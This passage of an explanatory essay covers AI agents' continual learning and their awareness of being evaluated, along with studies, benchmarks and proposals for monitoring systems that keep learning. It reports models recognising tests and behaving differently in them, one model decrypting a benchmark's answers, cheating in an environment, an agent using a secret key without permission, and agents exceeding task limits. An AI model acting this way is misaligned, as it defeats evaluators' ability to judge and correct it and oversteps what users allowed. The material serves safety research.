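Nesov also expects cost to shape what companies offer. A provider can serve many customers cheaply because they all use the same weights, and much of that saving would disappear if each customer had a fully retrained model. He therefore expects the first products to change perhaps a hundredth of the weights or less, using small add-ons such as LoRA. An add-on would be cheap enough to make for one workplace, but experiments so far have shown little about how much it could learn from ordinary events there.

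### Learning shared across copies

Unlike people, AI systems can share what they learn directly, by copying weights and files. Patel thinks this will make the eventual effect enormous. If copies of one model did every job in the economy and combined what they learned, a single system would in effect be learning every job at once, and it might become superintelligent without any further improvement in its design. He credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the idea that specialised agents could do the jobs and send their lessons back to a central model, which would train on them in batches.

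By December 2025 Patel expected the gains to diminish as the number of copies grew. The first thousand AI consultants might each learn a lot, but the millionth would rarely meet something that all the others had missed. The probability that at least one of n copies meets a particular lesson is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance that any one copy meets it. If p is one in a thousand, a thousand copies have a 63 per cent chance of finding the lesson, two thousand have 86 per cent, and five thousand have more than 99 per cent. After that, extra copies help only with rarer lessons.

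Pooling experience from other companies can't teach the model a fact about one company's billing program, because p in the formula is zero for every copy that works somewhere else. A million agents at other companies could teach the model that slow receipts often cause duplicate messages, which would be useful, but not that this program has a resend job. Companies may also refuse to let a provider train a shared model on their internal history.

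Within one company, pooling could be very effective. If fifty agents shared their notes, each could use the program's history as soon as one had written it down, and the company wouldn't lose that knowledge to resignations. A mistaken note would also reach all fifty at once. But adding agents can't make events happen sooner. A quarter still ends only four times a year, and a design decision may take years to prove wrong.

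### How divided researchers are, and what would settle it

A 2026 survey of AI safety researchers found almost no agreement on when agents will learn continually. Only ten people replied, one of whom asked the organisers not to present any answers, and not everyone answered every question. The organisers call the survey low-effort.

Five of seven respondents gave less than a 50 per cent chance that agents capable of continual learning would be widely used within three years, and three of those five gave less than 30 per cent. But four of six thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AI systems would be capable of continual learning. Transformative systems were defined as those able to do most of the world's full-time jobs, or work that earns over half of the world's wages. The highest and lowest answers to each of the three forecasting questions were 70 percentage points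 apart.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. One respondent gave 40 per cent for widespread use but about 65 per cent for working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. Another suggested that AI companies might already be close, because their internal agents can share so much through code and skill files. Two objected that the definition seemed to require changes to the weights, which would mean that even ten years of excellent notes wouldn't count as learning.

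Participants in the wider debate make different predictions, though they rarely state them as tests. Obtaining most of the findings in the table would require agents to stay in one real workplace for months.

| Finding | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Agents with notes keep pulling further ahead of reset copies for a year, with no change to their weights | Mowshowitz and Ball: notes and context are enough |
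| The lead stops growing after a few weeks, but training on the workplace restores the growth | Nesov: the first day on the job is a separate problem |
| The lead stops growing with every available method, while scores on short tests keep rising | Patel: learning on the job is a lasting bottleneck |
| AI-led research produces better learning methods much faster than people did | Kokotajlo: faster research will remove the bottleneck |
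| Newcomers take only an hour or two longer than maintainers, even on month-long jobs | Familiarity delays automation very little |
| Agents do as well under a supervisor new to the program as under its creator | Agents can find or replace the local knowledge that people now supply |

Companies could begin on the last of these straight away, since many already have agents working under long-serving engineers. If the agents' work got noticeably worse whenever those engineers went on holiday, the company would learn how much of the knowledge only the engineers still had.

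## What deep knowledge means for an AI system's awareness of its own situation

An agent that learns about a workplace also learns about its own situation there. After a year on the billing program, its notes might record who reviews its changes, which copy of the database contains invented customers, and that the team rehearses a mail failure on the first Friday of each month. The agent needs these facts to do its job well, but they would also help it tell a rehearsal from a real failure. This matters for safety because developers rely on tests to judge how a model will behave in real use.

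### General facts and local facts

Some facts a model can know about its situation apply to all AI models. Developers train them on text, reward some of their answers and test them before release. Other facts, such as the rehearsal on the first Friday, apply to only one deployment.

Models learn the general facts about their situation from training data, which includes a lot of writing about AI. For example, *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 has reasoned in detail about how a particular training method reinforces behaviour. Cam suggests that companies remove details of specific training environments, tests and oversight from the text they use to train potentially dangerous models, but admits that the case for this rests heavily on intuition. Filtering also would not stop an agent from learning local facts, because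 it learns those while working.

Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and projecting) help distinguish what each kind of knowledge adds. Suppose the agent finds that a customer with an odd name has stopped receiving invoices.

| Level | With general knowledge only | With local knowledge too |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | The customer's name looks invented | The name comes from the practice database |
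| Understanding | The task resembles published tests of AI agents | The team is rehearsing a mail failure |
| Projecting | Someone may score the result | No real customer is waiting, and the team will restore the database tonight |

General knowledge lets an agent guess what kind of situation it is in. Local knowledge can let it identify the specific event and what will follow. Local knowledge can also correct a wrong guess. For example, an agent might guess that a customer with an odd name is made up, but an agent that knows the customers can recognize a real one.

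### The first experiments

Early experiments tested whether a model could act on facts about itself that appeared only in its training data. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, but included no examples of Pangolin's answers. When later prompted for Pangolin's reply, some models answered in German. This worked only if the training text described the chatbot in many different ways, and larger models performed better.

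Models can also learn about their own habits from training. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a finding by Betley and colleagues that models could describe their tendency to make risky decisions or write insecure code without being trained to do so. An agent fine-tuned on its own past work at a company might therefore learn something about how it behaves there, as well as about the billing program.

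In 2024, the Situational Awareness Dataset divided the subject into seven parts. In one part, models had to say whether short excerpts came from a test or from real use. A year later, Needham and colleagues built a larger benchmark for this ability alone, with 1,000 full transcripts from 61 sources.

### Asking a model whether it is looking at a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, updated this method. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions with two possible answers. Most of the questions ask directly whether the conversation comes from a test, and a few ask about indirect signs, such as whether it seems to have arisen naturally. The score for a transcript is

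P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

where K is the number of questions, and each v is 1 if the answer points to a test and 0 if it points to real use.

The researchers then calculate the *AUROC*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with a tie counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. Suppose three tests score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and two real conversations score 0.6 and 0.2. The test scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a test and a real conversation, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

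Across 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Stronger models have since replaced all of these models, so current ones may well score higher.

Asking about tests could make a model suspect one. The AUROC partly allows for this, because adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged. But the question might raise suspicion more for some transcripts than for others, and a model might not answer honestly. Li and colleagues also found that every judging model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11 per cent of the variation in scores, so the judging models were responding partly to writing style rather than signs of a test.

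### How often models notice without a prompt

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise think about whether it is being tested. Researchers therefore also look for mentions of testing in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such mentions more often in Astra than in GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort.

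A model may be aware that it is being tested without saying so. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had significant rates of test awareness and did not always express it. The company now has an AI investigator examine models' internal activity with interpretability tools, and another model scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the investigator found test awareness connected to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the shares of transcripts that scored 6 or more.

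| Measure | Model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test in its reasoning, Apollo's safety tests | GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27.7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, very high effort | 41.1% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| Mentions a test in its reasoning, simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Internal activity connects a test to a choice, Anthropic's audits | Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
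| | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

On each measure, newer models show more awareness, but rates from different measures aren't comparable. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures across 37 open models and found that the measures mostly didn't correlate, so a single "awareness" score would be misleading.

The much lower rates in simulated coding work suggest that realistic tasks help. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes the method, in which the new model writes the next reply in real conversations from an earlier model. For Astra, OpenAI also simulated the results of tools. When another model was asked which of two continuations was real, it chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50 per cent, so the simulation was close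 but still detectable. Mentions of a test appeared in 0.76 per cent of the reasoning in the original conversations, compared with 9.6 per cent for Astra. But a mix of models produced the original conversations, so this gap doesn't show how realistic the simulation was.

### Whether noticing changes behaviour

Awareness of a test matters more because models can behave differently in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six behaved worse in the tests, though one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test or an incorrect one moved the results substantially, in opposite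 directions. The gap between tests and real use was also largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

One explanation is that a model responds to what it takes the test to be measuring. If it mistakes a safety test for a test of programming skill, it may ignore a warning so that it can finish the program. The comparison with real decisions is fair only if they are equally difficult, though, and safety tests usually concentrate on hard cases.

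Similarly, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models' statements about being tested have little effect on what they do.

But Claude Fable 5.2, one of the newest models, may be different. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran it in an environment that offers an obvious way to cheat. Adding one line that called the environment a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of attempts with cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. For Fable 5.1, the same line cut it only from 57 to 53 per cent. The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work on one environment. It also doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's finding, because the line hinted at the test's purpose as well as revealing that it was a test.

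Evaluators already have trouble because they are uncertain how awareness affects behaviour. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw in Astra were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment, because the model's rate of awareness was high and testing lasted only three days. Similarly, cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often awareness was connected to a choice in Mythos 5.2, but gives little or no estimate of whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

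### What expertise research predicts

Chess masters and fire officers recognise familiar kinds of situation quickly. If agents gain lasting memory with good cues, they should likewise learn to recognise recurring situations in their workplace, including tests and rehearsals, faster and from fewer signs.

A little probability shows why experience should reduce the number of signs an agent needs. After it sees a sign, the odds that it is in a test are

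odds after = odds before × P(sign if test) / P(sign if real)

Suppose one task in 200 on the billing program is a test, so the odds of a test start at 1 to 199. An odd customer name appears in 80 per cent of tests and, as far as a newcomer can tell, in 5 per cent of real tasks. For the newcomer, seeing such a name multiplies the odds by 16, which raises the probability of a test from 0.5 to about 7 per cent. The newcomer would need a second, independent sign of the same strength to get past 50 per cent. An agent that has worked there for a year might know that this type of name appears in only one real task in a thousand. For that agent, the name alone raises the probability to 80 per cent. If the agent had instead learned that odd names are common among real customers, the name would barely change its estimate.

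The prediction is weaker if agents don't get prompt feedback, which is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition. The fire officers always learned whether the building was burning, but an agent may never find out whether a task was a test. Without feedback, it could store a wrong guess and then treat it as a fact, as Claude did with its note about the mountain in *Pokémon Red*. A company could provide the feedback by telling its agents afterwards which tasks were tests.

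Recognising a repeated test is also different from recognising tests in general. As with the puzzles in Continual-ARC, a year of notes about the Friday rehearsal might help the agent easily recognise that rehearsal but not a safety test it had never seen.

No published experiment appears to have measured whether an agent gets better at recognizing tests as it accumulates memory in one workplace. The models in *EvalDetectBench* judge transcripts without any history of the place the transcripts came from. The nearest evidence concerns *dots*, always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026 and that run on Astra. OpenAI varied the time available to Astra from four minutes to a simulated year. Astra persisted after a warning had forbidden an action in 17.2 per cent of runs with four minutes and 15.0 per cent with a simulated year. But OpenAI doesn't report how test recognition changed,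 and having a simulated year available doesn't give an agent a year of experience.

A direct experiment would use two copies of an agent that had worked at one company for a year, one with its memory and one without. Researchers would give both copies the same mixture of real tasks and tests from that company, then compare how well they told the two apart, measured by AUROC, and how much of each transcript they needed. Adding tests of a kind the company had never run would show whether the agent was remembering particular tests or could spot tests in general.

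### Testing a system that goes on learning

Even a test that no model could recognise would have a second limitation: it describes the system on the day of the test. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, write a system's response as a draw from

p(y | z, x)

where x is the input, y is the output, and z is the system's state, which includes earlier exchanges, stored notes and weights. In a frozen system z never changes, so a result from before release still applies a year later. If the system learns, z is different for every copy and every week. Two agents that leave the developer identical may respond differently to the same fault report after a year at two companies.

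Some of these changes would be harmful even if nobody intended them. In one of their examples, a medical system that learned from many sympathetic conversations might become worse at reasoning about patients' privacy. A change in one trait can also affect others. They note that when a developer rewarded a "nerdy" conversational style, the model also began to mention goblins more often. Software that monitors the system can become less reliable too, because developers usually calibrate it on the version they release. It may raise false alarms about things the system has since learned to do properly, or miss new kinds of failure.

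Retesting after every change would be the obvious solution, but it is impractical for a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating how behaviour develops over time, in two stages:

1. Before release, evaluators run many copies through long series of interactions in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment. Evaluators write some of the inputs, simulated users who react to the system provide others, and in some runs the system chooses its own next step. At regular intervals the evaluators pause the learning, test each copy's abilities and tendencies, and plot the results.
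2. They use these records to train a *predictive monitor*. After release, it takes a system's current state and its likely next experiences, and forecasts how its behaviour will change. The forecast should state its own uncertainty, so that people can step in before the system becomes hard to predict.

The forecasts work only if similar systems with similar experiences stay similar. Suppose a small difference d₀ between two copies is multiplied by c in every session:

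dₙ = cⁿ d₀

If c is 0.9, less than 1 per cent of the difference remains after 50 sessions. If c is 1.1, the difference has grown more than a hundredfold, and forecasting has the same problem as predicting the weather a month ahead. The researchers therefore recommend designs that keep these differences shrinking, limit how much a system can learn before its next check, or pause and undo learning when forecasts become unreliable.

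Systems may also settle into several different patterns of behaviour, some of which never appear in sandbox runs. If 300 independent runs all end well, the true rate of bad outcomes could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That would be 1,000 of every 100,000 agents in use. The calculation also assumes that the sandbox resembles real work and that the system behaves the same in both, which may not hold if the system recognises the test. This problem may be worse for agents with memory, because a realistic test would need to include a believable year of notes.

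The proposal is an argument with no results yet. Its strongest part is the diagnosis, which already applies to agents that only keep notes. Pacchiardi and colleagues answer the objection that existing output filters are enough by saying that filters will still catch clearly harmful output but may detect new tendencies too late. They recommend starting with today's systems to find out how serious the obstacles are.

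OpenAI has run a small, similar test. Each dot did an initial task, five or ten related tasks and then a final task in the same environment. The limits on what it was allowed to do often changed between tasks without notice, and it had to infer them from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI flagged 8.6 per cent of samples for exceeding the intended task when there were five tasks in between, and 19.7 per cent when there were ten. None of the violations was severe, and a typical one was carrying information from one task into an unrelated task.

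However, a longer series gives agents more chances to make mistakes. If a flag could come from any task in the series, a constant error rate per task would have raised the total from 8.6 per cent over seven tasks to about 14 per cent over twelve. Only the rest of the increase would suggest that the agents became less careful as they went on. A test at release with one task per session couldn't have detected either effect.

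### How lasting memory could help

The dots' mistakes are also an argument for deeper local knowledge. They had to work out unstated limits, much like the rule about quarter-ends, and an agent that knew the workplace better should break fewer of them. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra used a service's secret key to read messages without asking permission. Astra might not have done this if it had known whom to ask and that people there expect to be asked, although a generally more cautious agent would also have stopped.

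Local knowledge could also keep an agent from mistaking a real environment for a simulated one, which is a more dangerous error. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, though the institute couldn't tell how much this influenced Astra's actions. It noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their assigned task. An agent that knows which server handles real customers has less reason to make that error.

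Notes also let people see part of what an agent knows. If its file includes "first Friday: mail rehearsal", a reviewer can read that line and allow for it when interpreting the agent's behaviour that day. If the same fact were fine-tuned into the weights, the reviewer would have no such line to read. This is why Pacchiardi and colleagues list human-readable memory among the defences that should accompany their method. But a reviewer sees only what the agent wrote down, and a model can draw conclusions from its notes without recording them. The model's written reasoning doesn't fully make up for this, since OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its behaviour than its predecessor's did.

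Much of the awareness researchers have measured arose without lasting memory. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus said during a retrieval test that someone might have inserted the out-of-place sentence to check whether it was paying attention. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's mentions of testing rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

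Training can produce related habits even when that isn't its aim. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it. OpenAI takes the term from tabletop games, where a player may choose a move using knowledge that their character doesn't have. According to Li and colleagues, such reasoning appeared in OpenAI's o3 model purely from reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. An agent without its notes would therefore be worse at its job but could still recognise many tests.
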